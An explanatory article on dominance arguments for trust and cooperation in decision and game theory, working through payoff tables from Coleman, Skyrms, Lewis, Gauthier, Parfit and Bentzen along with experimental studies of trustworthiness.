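# Dominance arguments for trust and cooperation when an agent's goals conflict

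## What a dominance argument for trust claims

A dominance argument for trust is an argument that one party (the trustor) should rely on another (the trustee) because relying leaves the trustor better off whatever the trustee then does. Dominance is a concept in decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, and in game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what several parties do. If the argument succeeds, the trustor does not have to estimate how likely the trustee is to betray it. Most reasons for trusting someone are of a different kind, such as the trustee's good record or a motive to honor the trust.

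A dominance argument for trust would be most useful when the trustor lacks evidence about the other party. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, illustrates the difficulty with a game used in experiments on trust. An investor has £100 and may send any part of it to a trustee. Whatever she sends is quadrupled, and the trustee may keep it all or return some. If she sends everything and he splits the £400 equally, she ends up with £200; if he keeps it, she has nothing. If they will deal only once and she knows nothing about him, it is hard to see what would make sending the money rational. She would not need evidence about him if sending were the better choice whatever he did, but in this game it isn't, because she loses £100 if he keeps the money. Whether a dominance argument works for another decision depends on what the trustor stands to gain and lose and, if the trustor has several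 goals, on which of them are counted.

### Dominance and the sure-thing principle

Decision theorists represent a choice as a table. Each row is an option, and each column is a state, which is a way the world might be that the agent does not choose. In decisions about trust, the states are mostly what the other party might do. Each cell contains a utility, a number for how good that outcome is by the agent's own standards.

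Option A *strictly dominates* option B if A has higher utility in every state, and *weakly dominates* B if A does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. If u(A, s) is the utility of A in state s, strict dominance requires u(A, s) > u(B, s) for every s. Weak dominance requires u(A, s) ≥ u(B, s) for every s, with strict inequality for at least one s.

If option A is better than option B in every state, an agent can prefer A without knowing how likely the states are. An option's expected utility is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. A's lead over B is therefore p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + …, where each p is the probability of a state and each d is the amount by which A beats B in it. If every d is positive, the sum is positive too, because probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. The probabilities then affect only the size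 of A's lead. With weak dominance, some of the d's are zero, so A has no lead if the agent is certain that none of the states favouring A will occur. The agent must therefore still judge that at least one such state is possible. The sum also uses the same probabilities for both options, which is legitimate only if the choice does not change how likely the states are.

A dominance argument depends only on which option is better in each column of the decision table, not on how much better it is, so an advantage of one unit counts as much as an advantage of a thousand.

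The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known defence of this way of reasoning in 1954, calling it the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is deciding whether to buy a property and thinks the next presidential election matters to the decision. He realises that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. He should therefore buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage knew of almost no other principle of decision that people accept so readily, but he left it informal because stating it exactly would have introduced undefined notions of knowledge and possibility.

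Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, prove that two of the axioms Savage drew from the principle are each equivalent to a dominance condition. The first condition covers cases in which Savage's businessman, once he knows who won the election, knows exactly what buying and not buying will bring him. The second covers cases in which he compares the two options in light of what he has learned but is still unsure how either will turn out. Decisions about trust are often of the second kind, because "the trustee keeps the bargain" seldom picks out a single outcome. An agent that prefers trusting on that supposition, and also on the supposition of betrayal, may still conclude that it should trust. The proofs assume that the agent can rank any two options, which an agent with several goals may be unable to do.

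Case-by-case reasoning is reliable only if the list of cases is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of a candidate's supporter who reasons that her vote is futile if few others turn out and superfluous if many do, so she should stay at home either way. This looks like a dominance argument, but it omits the case in which the others fall exactly one vote short, where voting is better. An argument that trusting is better "if they help and if they don't" can have the same fault, since a trustee may also help late, or help and then ask for something in return.

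### The basic trust decision

The standard account of trust as a decision comes from the sociologist James Coleman. *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (Coleman, 1982) describes several cases, including one at the merchant bank Hambros. A Norwegian shipowner rang the bank on a Friday afternoon because a yard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The manager arranged the payment within minutes, with no contract or paperwork. Coleman identifies features that this case shares with other cases of trust. The trustor acts, rather than merely feeling confident. The action gives the trustee resources to do something they otherwise could not. Compared with withholding those resources, the trustor ends up better off if the trustee proves trustworthy and worse off if not.

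A table with invented figures has the same form:

| | Trustee honours the trust | Trustee betrays it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | +6 | −4 |
| **Withhold** | 0 | 0 |

Neither row dominates, because trusting is better in the left-hand column and withholding is better in the right-hand one. The trustor's choice therefore depends on how likely each column is. Let p be the probability that the trustee honours the trust. The expected utility of trusting is 6p − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 4, while withholding always yields 0. Trusting has the higher expected utility only if p is greater than 0.4.

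Coleman derives a general rule by treating trust as a bet. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the bet is worth taking if p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G, where p is the probability that the trust is honoured, L is the possible loss and G is the possible gain. This is equivalent to p > L/(L + G), which gives a threshold of 4/10 for the table above. In the investor's game, if she sends everything and an even split is the good outcome, she could gain or lose £100, so the threshold is one half. The threshold was much higher for Hambros, which could lose £200,000 and stood to gain the shipowner's future business. If that business had been worth, say, £10,000, the manager would have had to think repayment more than 95 per cent likely.

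Coleman observes that the probability is often the least well known of the three quantities, and that trustors gather information to move their estimate of it well away from the threshold. Merchant bankers' business depends on such information. A trustor with a dominance argument would not need to estimate the probability at all. The table would support such an argument only if the −4 rose above 0, so that even a betrayed trustor gained by having trusted. At exactly 0, the dominance would be weak. Philosophers who count accepted risk as part of trust, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* does, might not call the result trust.

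### Three games

The trustee in that table is only a column. Where both parties have a choice to make, each one's act is a state from the other's point of view, and game theorists usually speak of cooperating and defecting instead of trusting and withholding. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, a prosecutor invites two prisoners in separate cells to confess. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, yet both would rather that both kept silent than that both confessed. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* has the usual figures. These are one player's payoffs, and the other player faces the same table:

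| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting strictly dominates, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two players who follow this argument get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only their own payoffs to conclude that they should defect. So dominance reasoning does not inherently favour trust, and its best-known use is an argument against cooperating.

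Whether defecting dominates depends on which options are available. If both players can also stay out, for a payoff between 1 and 3, defecting no longer dominates, because staying out is better against a defector. Similarly, an argument that trusting is better than withholding trust does not show that trusting is better than lending half the sum or asking for security.

In the *assurance game*, or stag hunt, nothing dominates. Two hunters each choose between hunting stag, which takes both of them, and hunting hare, which either can do alone. In Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, a hare is worth 3, a stag hunted together is worth 4 to each, and a hunter who goes after stag alone gets 0:

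| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

Hunting stag is better than hunting hare if the other hunter also hunts stag, and worse if he doesn't. It is Coleman's bet, with a possible gain of 1 and a possible loss of 3 compared with the guaranteed 3 from hunting hare, so it is worth taking only if the chance that the other hunter joins is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare will therefore hunt hare. Two hunters can still get the stag, but they need what Skyrms calls "a measure of trust".

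Repetition can make cooperating the better policy with the right partner, but not with every partner. Skyrms works out a case in which two players face a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, and have a 60% chance of playing again after each round. A player who cooperates until the other defects, then always defects, gets 7.5 on average against a partner who does the same, while a constant defector would get 7. Against a constant defector, that player gets 4 on average, while always defecting would get 5, so the repeated game is another stag hunt.

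A dominance argument for trust requires a different kind of payoff table, and Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, describes one called *Prisoner's Delight*. Two men sit one behind the other in a rowing boat, each with his own pair of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. Each man has reason to row whatever the other does, because his rowing gets them there if the other rests and gets them there sooner if the other rows. In Skyrms's payoffs, a man gets 3 for rowing and 2 for resting when the other rows, and 1 for rowing and 0 for resting when the other does not. Rowing dominates, even though a man who rows alone gets 1 while his idle companion gets 2. The companion's payoff doesn't affect the comparison unless the rower cares about it.

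### Which goals the numbers stand for

The payoffs in these tables depend on what the agent wants. Skyrms turns the rowing boat example into a prisoner's dilemma by taking away the dinner and making the men very tired, while keeping the boat and oars the same. The men would still like to be across the lake, but each now prefers not to row whatever the other does.

An agent's *goal structure* consists of the goals it has, whose welfare they concern, and how it weighs or ranks them. Suppose a man in the boat wants his dinner and also wants to rest. Rowing dominates if he considers only dinner, and sitting still dominates if he considers only rest. Each argument is sound for one goal, but he still does not know what to do. When an agent has several goals, somebody can fill in the table with the figures for one of them, find a dominant row, and present that as the answer for the whole agent.

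How often this trouble arises depends on whether the goals all apply at once. A goal is *context-independent* if it has the same importance to the agent whatever the situation, the partner or the options, and *context-dependent* if it matters in some situations and little or not at all in others. The closest match in the literature to these working definitions is the work of the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who explain choices by the properties of the options that motivate the agent. In *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), an agent may care about different properties in different contexts, which classical choice theory does not allow for. The agent may also care about a property that involves the context itself, such as whether an option fits the social norm there. A standing wish to respect local custom is still context-independent as defined here, because it matters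 equally everywhere even though it calls for different conduct in different places.

Suppose the Hambros manager cares only about the bank's money when he is at his desk, and cares about the shipowner, an old friend, only when they meet socially. On the Friday afternoon he is considering only the bank's money, so an argument that lending is best for the bank in every state would be enough for him to decide. Both goals could apply at once only in an unusual case, for instance if the friend asked for the loan over dinner. Now suppose instead that he cares about the bank and his friend all the time and to the same degree. Both goals bear on every loan he considers, even if one of them sometimes gives no reason either way. From the same argument he learns only that lending is best for the bank. He still has to ask whether it is best for his friend and, if the answers differ, how the two goals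 compare.

The first step in testing a dominance argument for trust is to check independence, meaning that the trustee would act the same way whichever option the trustor chose. Without independence, comparing the options state by state proves little. The second step is to list all the options and states and compare the options on a single goal. The third is to add the agent's other goals to the same table, each with its own figures. If trusting does not come out ahead on every goal, the next question is whether the agent can weigh the goals against each other. If it can, the weighted figures form a new table, and the next step is to test that for dominance. The last step is to check choices over time, since an agent can trust for the sake of one goal today, withdraw for the sake of another tomorrow, and end up worse off on both.

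## Checking that the other party's conduct does not depend on your choice

A dominance argument requires that the agent's act not change the state, a condition decision theorists call act-state independence. When this condition fails, an option can be better in every column of the table and still be the worse choice.

Suppose a shopkeeper tells her assistant each morning whether she will check the till that evening or trust his count. Checking takes time worth £10. If he steals, he takes £100, and she won't get it back even if she catches him. With these invented figures, the table is:

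| | Assistant is honest | Assistant steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust the count** | 0 | −100 |
| **Check the till** | −10 | −110 |

Trusting is £10 better in both columns, so it strictly dominates. But the assistant may be honest partly because he fears a check. If he steals on 20 per cent of days without a check and 2 per cent of days with one, trusting costs her £20 a day on average, while checking costs £12. The dominance argument does not justify trusting him in that case, because it assumes he is equally likely to steal whether or not she checks.

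### Choosing the states

The remedy is to describe the states in a way that the choice can't affect. "The assistant steals" is a bad state for this purpose, because he decides after hearing what the shopkeeper will do. A better state is his policy, meaning what he would do in response to each option, since he can have a policy before she decides anything. With two options and two possible responses, there are four policies:

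| | Never steals | Steals only if unchecked | Steals only if checked | Always steals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust the count** | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| **Check the till** | −10 | −10 | −110 | −110 |

Neither row dominates now, because checking is better if he steals only when unchecked. The theft rates above would fit an 80 per cent chance that he never steals, an 18 per cent chance that he steals only if unchecked and a 2 per cent chance that he always steals. These probabilities again give averages of −£20 and −£12, but each is now the same for both rows.

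Dominance is much harder to achieve in a table of the other party's policies. If the table includes every policy, one column is for a trustee who betrays if trusted and behaves well otherwise. In that column, trusting has its worst outcome and withholding trust has its best, so trusting strictly dominates only if its worst outcome is better than the best outcome of withholding. Even in the rowing boat of Skyrms's Prisoner's Delight, rowing fails this test. A man gets 1 for rowing alone and 2 for resting while his companion rows, so he should rest if his companion will row only when he doesn't. Rowing dominates if neither man can react to the other, or if the man can rule out such a companion. But ruling out policies requires knowledge of the other party, which a dominance argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

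Describing the states differently can also help the case for trust. In *The Self-Fulfilling Property of Trust*, Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo (2007) consider a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn, and assume the second player has one of two policies: cooperate if and only if the first player does, or always defect. With the usual payoffs, a first player who cooperates gets 3 from a conditional cooperator and 0 from a defector, while one who defects gets 1 from either, so defecting no longer dominates. Cooperating is then a bet that could gain 2 or lose 1 relative to defecting, and by Coleman's rule it is worth taking if the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is above one third.

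### Whether trust makes people trustworthy

Some philosophers think that "honours if trusted" is a common policy because trust itself gives people a reason to be reliable. Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, defines trust in its full sense as openly relying on someone in the expectation that this will strengthen their reason and motive to prove reliable. A trustor may expect this because she thinks the trustee is already trustworthy or wants other people's good opinion. Her reliance shows that she thinks well of him, and he can keep her good opinion only by honouring the trust. She could therefore have a reason to trust someone whose character she doesn't know, provided he cares about esteem and she will find out what he did. She still has to judge how much he cares, so the argument suggests that betrayal is less likely but doesn't establish dominance.

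Bacharach and colleagues tested whether people honour trust because they believe that someone trusts them. They ran the experiment at Oxford in 2001 with 80 people, half of them trustors. Each trustor stated how likely she thought her partner was to honour her trust. Each trustee then saw the average statement of three other trustors and guessed what his own partner had stated. Because no trustor's statement went to her own partner in that round, she had little reason to exaggerate. Finally, both partners chose at the same moment. Honoured trust earned each of them £3, while betrayed trust cost the trustor £3 and earned the trustee £4.50. The three versions of the game differed only in what happened if the trustor withheld:

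| Game | Payoffs from withholding (trustor, trustee) | Trustees who honoured | Estimated rate as the trustee's guess rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gratuitous** | £0, £3 | 27% | 21% throughout |
| **Kind** | £0, £0 | 40% | 21% to 70% |
| **Needy** | −£1.50, £0 | 52% | 21% to 92% |

Trustees who thought their partner was confident in them honoured trust more often, but only when being trusted did them a favour. In the gratuitous game, they would have had £3 even if their partner hadn't trusted them, and their belief about the partner's confidence made no difference.

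The causation could run the other way. A trustee who already intends to honour trust may assume that most people would, and that trustors therefore expect it. Bacharach and colleagues reply that such projection would produce the same relation between guesses and conduct in all three games, but they found that the relation differed between games.

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues were not persuaded. For *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2007), they ran three experiments in which each decision-maker saw the actual prediction of the person they were paired with. The people making the predictions did not know that anyone else would see them. In the first experiment, 84 people each divided 120 Swedish kronor between themselves and a stranger. The correlation between the amount the stranger expected and the amount given was −0.075, which was not statistically different from zero. The correlation was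 also close to zero in two trust games. Ellingsen and colleagues add that the Oxford study didn't report how trustees' conduct related to the averages they saw. That is a serious gap, because a trustee's own intentions could have shaped his guess but not the average.

Later results are mixed. In *Guilt averse or reciprocal?* (2018), an attempt to shift trustees' beliefs about what trustors expected had no pronounced effect overall. Opposite reactions from two types of people might have cancelled out, but the evidence for this was not very clear. Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2009) found in *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?* that people behaved less trustworthily when they saw that little was expected of them.

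In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) compared guilt at disappointing the trustor with dislike of unequal outcomes as motives for honouring trust. The experiment doubled the trustor's payoff from withholding trust or from having it honoured. Guilt should then make trustees honour trust more often, because betrayal would disappoint the trustor more. Dislike of being worse off than others should make them honour it less often, because they would get €8 while the trustor got €16. The share of trustees who honoured trust fell from 44 to 20 per cent, which favours dislike of unequal outcomes as the motive.

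If Stringhi is right, trustees respond mainly to the payoffs, and a trustor can list their policies without considering how confident she appears. If Pettit's account is right, her manner matters too, so lending cheerfully and lending with a warning need separate rows in the decision table. Lending against security also needs its own row, since Bacharach and colleagues suggest that financial incentives can signal a lack of confidence and make people less inclined to honour trust.

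### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

One party's choice can also be evidence about the other's without affecting it. Suppose two people who reason in almost exactly the same way face a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Neither can influence the other, but whatever reasoning leads one to defect will probably lead the other to do the same.

Let m be the probability that the two players' choices match, whichever choice a player makes. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates can expect 3m + 0(1 − m), or 3m. One who defects can expect 1m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 4m. These are *conditional* expected values, because they use the probability of each outcome given the player's choice. Cooperating has the higher value if 3m > 5 − 4m, that is, if m exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If m is 90 per cent, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. If m is 60 per cent, cooperating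 is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

Redefining the states as policies makes no difference here. The near-copy can't respond to a choice he can't observe, so his only policies are to cooperate regardless or to defect regardless. The table therefore has the same two columns as before, and defecting is still better in both.

David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the prisoners' dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a clear box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, it left the box empty. Taking both boxes gets the agent $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, yet agents who take only the opaque box usually leave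 with far more money.

Lewis describes a prisoner's dilemma with the same sums. Each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the *other* leaves his $1,000 behind. For each prisoner, the other's choice replaces the prediction. Lewis points out that nobody needs to make a prediction in advance, as long as something outside the agent's control indicates what he will do. The choice of a similar enough person facing the same problem is such an indication. The prisoners need not be very similar, because with these sums, leaving the $1,000 has the higher conditional expected value once the chance that they choose alike exceeds 50.05 per cent.

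*Causal decision theorists*, including Lewis, say that an agent should consider only what its act would bring about. Let q be the probability that the near-copy cooperates. Since neither choice affects q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting 1 + 4q, so defecting is better by 1 + q whatever q is. One argument for defecting is that a friend who could see into the other room would advise it whatever she saw, and the player knows this without asking her.

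A second argument uses a case in which following the evidence seems plainly mistaken. In this case, smoking is harmless, but one gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Someone who gives up smoking to get evidence that he lacks the gene gets better news about his health but does not improve it. Causal theorists say that someone who cooperates with a near-copy makes the same mistake.

*Evidential decision theorists* recommend the act with the higher conditional expected value. They point out that if m is high, players who cooperate mostly get 3 and players who defect mostly get 1, so anyone betting on which player would do better would back the one who cooperates. When the match is certain, no player gets 5 or 0, so it is odd to defect out of hope for the 5 or fear of the 0.

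Defenders of evidential theory also answer the smoking case, with the tickle defence. A smoker can usually notice his own desire to smoke. Once he knows he has it, smoking gives him no further evidence about his genes, so the theory doesn't require him to quit. This defence is harder to apply to the near-copy case, because the two players match in how they reason from their desires to a choice, and a player doesn't know what he will choose until he has finished reasoning.

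Causal theorists reply that cooperators do better only because they tend to face partners who cooperate, and that each would have got more by defecting against the same partner. Evidential theorists accept this but don't think it matters, because a player can't treat his partner's conduct as settled while ignoring what his own choice indicates about it. The two sides agree about every figure but disagree about whether the independence required for dominance reasoning means only that the act doesn't affect the state, or also that it isn't evidence about the state.

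For a dominance argument *in favour of* trust, the dispute often makes no difference. In Prisoner's Delight, if m is the probability that the other man makes the same choice, a man who rows can expect 3m + 1(1 − m) and one who rests can expect 0m + 2(1 − m). Rowing has the higher conditional value whenever m exceeds one quarter, so the case for rowing is stronger if the other man thinks alike. The two theories disagree only if he is very likely to do the opposite.

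### Dispositions that other people can read

The other party may also respond to the kind of agent it is dealing with. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this possibility in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A *straightforward maximiser*, in his terms, does whatever is best for her at the time. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, provided she does better this way than if nobody cooperated. Gauthier holds that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

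With the usual payoffs, suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward maximisers. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and then both cooperate. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind 20 per cent of the time, and then she cooperates while the other defects. Otherwise everyone defects. A constrained maximiser then averages 1.7 and a straightforward one 1.4. If the rate of mistakes rises to 40 per cent, the averages are 1.6 and 1.8. In this population, constrained maximisers do better only if they are more than two and a half times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled by a straightforward maximiser.

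Gauthier's claim is about acts as well as dispositions. Once her partner has committed to cooperating, a constrained maximiser could get 5 by defecting but gets only 3 by keeping her word. Gauthier says that keeping it is still rational, because the act comes from a disposition that was rational to have. This resembles resolute choice in decision theory, which means carrying out an earlier plan even when abandoning it would now be better.

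Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that it can be rational to acquire such a disposition but denies that this makes it rational to act on it. He imagines living on a desert island with a man who keeps threatening to explode a bomb unless Parfit obeys him. Both men are transparent (each can tell how the other is disposed to act), so Parfit can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a lapse, the other man threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit gives him a coconut. Gauthier's original view implies that it is rational for Parfit to keep the coconut and die, and Gauthier at first accepted this.

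Gauthier later revised his view to say that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made their life go better. In Parfit's revised example, the disposition has already saved his life once, and rescuers have just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Because the disposition has benefited him on balance, Gauthier's revised view still implies that he should act on it and die. Gauthier could avoid this by saying that a disposition justifies an act only while having it is still beneficial. But then he could no longer show that people should always keep their promises, because trustworthiness benefits people when others are deciding whether to deal with them, and those decisions may already have been made by the time someone could secretly break a promise.

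Gauthier's main reply came in a discussion of nuclear deterrence, where a sincere intention to retaliate might prevent an attack. He argued that if a policy is rational, the actions it requires can't be irrational. Lewis disagreed, holding that it could be rational to intend retaliation but irrational to carry it out. Parfit sides with Lewis, arguing that the intention or disposition is enough for the policy to succeed and that the acts that follow are unwelcome side effects.

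In Parfit's most extreme example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats are useless, and while insane he burns his own manuscripts. Gauthier answered that the crazy behaviour is rational because it convinces the robber. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and is already convinced. Burning the manuscripts now achieves nothing, but it is still rational on Gauthier's view because it comes from a beneficial disposition. This is a strong objection to the claim that acts are rational when they come from beneficial dispositions. It does not undermine the case for becoming trustworthy, and Parfit notes that under the ordinary self-interest theory, too, people should acquire beneficial dispositions if they can.

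Defecting beats cooperating against any partner whose move is already settled, but being a defector doesn't beat being a constrained maximiser if partners can tell which you are. A dominance argument about acts therefore doesn't show which disposition to have.

### Deciding which case applies

Someone testing a dominance argument for trust can work through these questions in order:

1. **Can the trustee find out what you chose before acting?** If so, use the trustee's policies as the states, and give a separate row to each way of trusting that might get a different response.
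2. **Could the trustee have judged what kind of agent you are?** If so, make one table for the choice of disposition and another for the choice of act. A dominant row in one doesn't settle the other.
3. **Would learning your own choice change your estimate of the trustee's?** If so, work out the conditional expected values. If they favour the dominant option, causal and evidential theorists agree on it. If they don't, the argument holds only for someone who accepts causal decision theory.
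4. **Is the answer to all three questions no?** Then the trustee's acts can serve as the states, and the ordinary comparison, column by column, is sound.

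## Testing the argument for an agent with one goal

In the basic trust table, trusting fails to dominate only because the trustor loses 4 if the trustee betrays her. An agent with a single goal has two ways to make trusting dominant. It can change the payoffs so that being betrayed is no worse than withholding trust, or it can find a reason to leave betrayal out of the table.

### Changing the payoffs

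Suppose an insurer promises to pay the trustor 5 if the trustee betrays her. Betrayal then leaves her with −4 + 5, or +1. The figures are invented, like those in the original table:

| | Trustee honours the trust | Trustee betrays it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust, with insurance** | +6 | +1 |
| **Withhold** | 0 | 0 |

Trusting is now better in both columns, so it strictly dominates. Any payment above 4 has this effect. If the insurer charges a premium, both figures in the top row fall by that amount, so with a payment of 5 the premium must be below 1 for trusting to remain strictly dominant.

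The argument also passes the harder test, in which the states are the trustee's policies, because the truster's worst result from trusting is +1 and withholding gives her 0. If insurance made the trustee more likely to betray her, her average gain would fall, but she would still do better by trusting than by withholding.

All this assumes that the insurer pays. If it might not, the table needs a third column for betrayal without compensation, where trusting again brings −4. The trustor then has to rely on evidence about the insurer instead of the trustee. She may find the insurer easier to judge, especially if a bank already holds the money. If the trustee himself promises the compensation, she gains very little, since he could break that promise too.

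Trusting can also be dominant without compensation if the agent has nothing left to lose. Suppose a market trader has fruit that will rot overnight and no customers left. A stranger offers to sell it in the next town and bring back half the money. If he keeps everything, she has no fruit and no money by morning, just as if she had refused. If he comes back with her half, she gains, so trusting him weakly dominates refusing. If she would otherwise have to pay someone to take the rotten fruit away, trusting him strictly dominates.

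Askari and two co-authors studied a two-player game with this feature. In Askari, Eshaghi Gordji and Zarei (2018), in *The dynamic framework of decision-making*, one player's payoffs are as follows, and the other player faces the same table:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

Cooperating weakly dominates because a player gets 1 either way against a defector and gains 1 by cooperating against a cooperator. If q is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating raises a player's expected payoff by q. But if each player is certain that the other will defect, q is zero for both and neither has a reason to cooperate. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can do better by changing only his own choice. Askari and colleagues call the trust in this game weak and fragile.

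They name the game after Rostam, a hero of the Persian epic *Shahnameh*, who conceals his name from his son Sohrab, a young warrior, and kills him in a fight. In the model, Rostam should give his name and Sohrab should refuse to fight, but each does the opposite. Askari and colleagues explain this by supposing that each man wants the other to lose. A player with that goal should defect, because defecting limits the other player's payoff to 1, while cooperating lets him have 3 or 4. As in the rowing boat, a different goal reverses the dominance argument. The explanation doesn't fit Sohrab very well, because in the paper's version of the story he suspects who his opponent is and asks him to sit down and talk.

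### Ruling out what the other party will not do

The other approach keeps the payoffs and removes columns. Bentzen (2011), in *Deontic Reasoning with Incomplete Trust*, developed a version of it in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In his model, trusting someone means assuming they won't choose a dominated option.

One of his examples has a Victim, whom a criminal is holding up, and a Hero, who could come to help. The Victim has to decide whether to resist. If he resists and the Hero helps, nobody gets hurt and the criminal goes to jail. If only the Hero acts, the criminal dies and both of the others suffer bad wounds. If neither acts, the criminal kills the Victim quickly. If the Victim resists alone, the criminal tortures him to death. Bentzen ranks these outcomes from 4 down to 1:

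| | Hero helps | Hero does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim resists** | 4 | 1 |
| **Victim does not resist** | 3 | 2 |

Each cell has one number because the Victim and the Hero rank the outcomes the same way. The Hero compares the columns. Helping is better by 4 to 1 if the Victim resists and by 3 to 2 if he doesn't, so helping strictly dominates. The Victim compares the rows and finds no dominant option, since resisting is better if the Hero helps and worse if he doesn't.

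Now suppose the Victim trusts the Hero in Bentzen's sense. The Victim strikes out the right-hand column, because not helping is a dominated option for the Hero. In the remaining column, resisting is better by 4 to 3, so he should resist. He uses only dominance reasoning, but he has to assume that the Hero won't choose a dominated option.

Sometimes one party's trust isn't enough. In another of Bentzen's examples, a Doctor in the jungle needs medicine from a distant town. She can walk through the mountains, go down the river by boat, or abandon the journey. A Guide who lives nearby must decide whether to come and help her. They can't communicate, and again they share one ranking:

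| | Guide comes | Guide stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor walks** | 5 | 4 |
| **Doctor goes by boat** | 6 | 3 |
| **Doctor abandons the journey** | 1 | 2 |

At first, the only dominated option is the Doctor's option of abandoning the journey, which is worse than walking, whatever the Guide does. The Guide has no dominated option, because coming is better if the Doctor travels but worse if she stays at home. She therefore can't yet infer anything about his choice from knowing that he will avoid dominated options.

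If the Guide trusts the Doctor, he can strike out the bottom row. Coming is then better for him whether she walks (5 against 4) or takes the boat (6 against 3). If the Doctor trusts the Guide and trusts him to trust her, she can follow his reasoning and strike out the column in which he stays at home. She has a dominant option only after striking out that column, and it is to go by boat (6 against 5). If she trusted the Guide but thought he might not trust her, she couldn't rule out ending up on the river without him, which is worse for her than walking alone.

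Game theorists call this procedure *iterated elimination*. Each round removes every party's dominated options, and the next round repeats the test on the options that remain. In Bentzen's general model, every party has a finite number of options, so the process must end. At a given level of trust, an agent ought to do something if every option it has left involves doing it. Bentzen proves that obligations at the same level never conflict, that they persist at higher levels of trust, and that an agent can always do what it ought to do.

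Bentzen's definition lets a party eliminate options that are only weakly dominated. This makes the procedure less secure, since one party may eliminate an option because of a single state, which another party may then eliminate. With weak dominance, the result can also depend on the order of elimination. Bentzen avoids this by eliminating all parties' dominated options at the same time. In the two examples above, every elimination relies on strict dominance, so neither problem arises.

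### What the assumption is worth

The Victim's conclusion depends on treating the Hero's help as certain. Bentzen's numbers only rank the outcomes, so they don't measure how much the Victim loses if the Hero doesn't help. If they did measure how good the outcomes are, resisting would have the higher expected utility whenever the chance of help was above one half. Changing the figure for death by torture to −100, and keeping the other three, leaves the ranking and the argument from elimination the same. But resisting then has the higher expected utility only if the chance of help is above 102/103, or about 99 per cent, so a Victim who is 95 per cent sure of the Hero should not resist.

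So the elimination argument avoids the need for a probability by assuming that it is one. Bentzen shows which assumptions would be enough to justify trust, but he doesn't claim that they are always reasonable. He says that whether agents are justified in trusting each other depends on the context. His result is still useful because a trustor can ask whether she has good evidence that the other party understands the situation and avoids dominated options, which may be easier to answer than whether he will betray her.

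The method doesn't work when no option is dominated. Bentzen describes two friends who must each decide, without being able to talk, whether to go into town to meet someone. The outcome is worth 3 if both go, 2 if both stay at home, and 1 if only one goes. Neither option is dominated for either friend, so no amount of this kind of trust gives them a reason to go, even though they agree completely about which outcome is best. In Bentzen's logic it ought to be the case that each friend goes, since the best outcome requires it, but it doesn't follow that either friend ought to go. He suggests that reasoning as a group might help them. If staying at home together were exactly as good as meeting in town, they couldn't decide between the two even by reasoning as a group.

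A greater limitation for conflicts between goals is that all parties share one ranking. The ranking is also common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Victim can work out what the Hero will do because he knows that the Hero shares his ranking. A Hero who also cared about his own safety might have a different dominant option, and the Victim would need to know that before ruling out any options. Bentzen's model therefore covers cases where cooperation is uncertain even though nobody's interests conflict.

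### The same reasoning when the parties want different things

Iterated elimination doesn't require a shared ranking. If the parties have different payoffs but everyone knows them, each can still rule out the other's dominated options. In most decisions about trust, though, the result is an argument for withholding trust.

In the Oxford trust experiment, for example, betraying weakly dominated honouring for a trustee who wanted only money. It paid him more if his partner trusted him and made no difference if she withheld. A trustor who therefore rules out honouring expects to lose £3 by trusting, which is worse than withholding in all three versions of the game.

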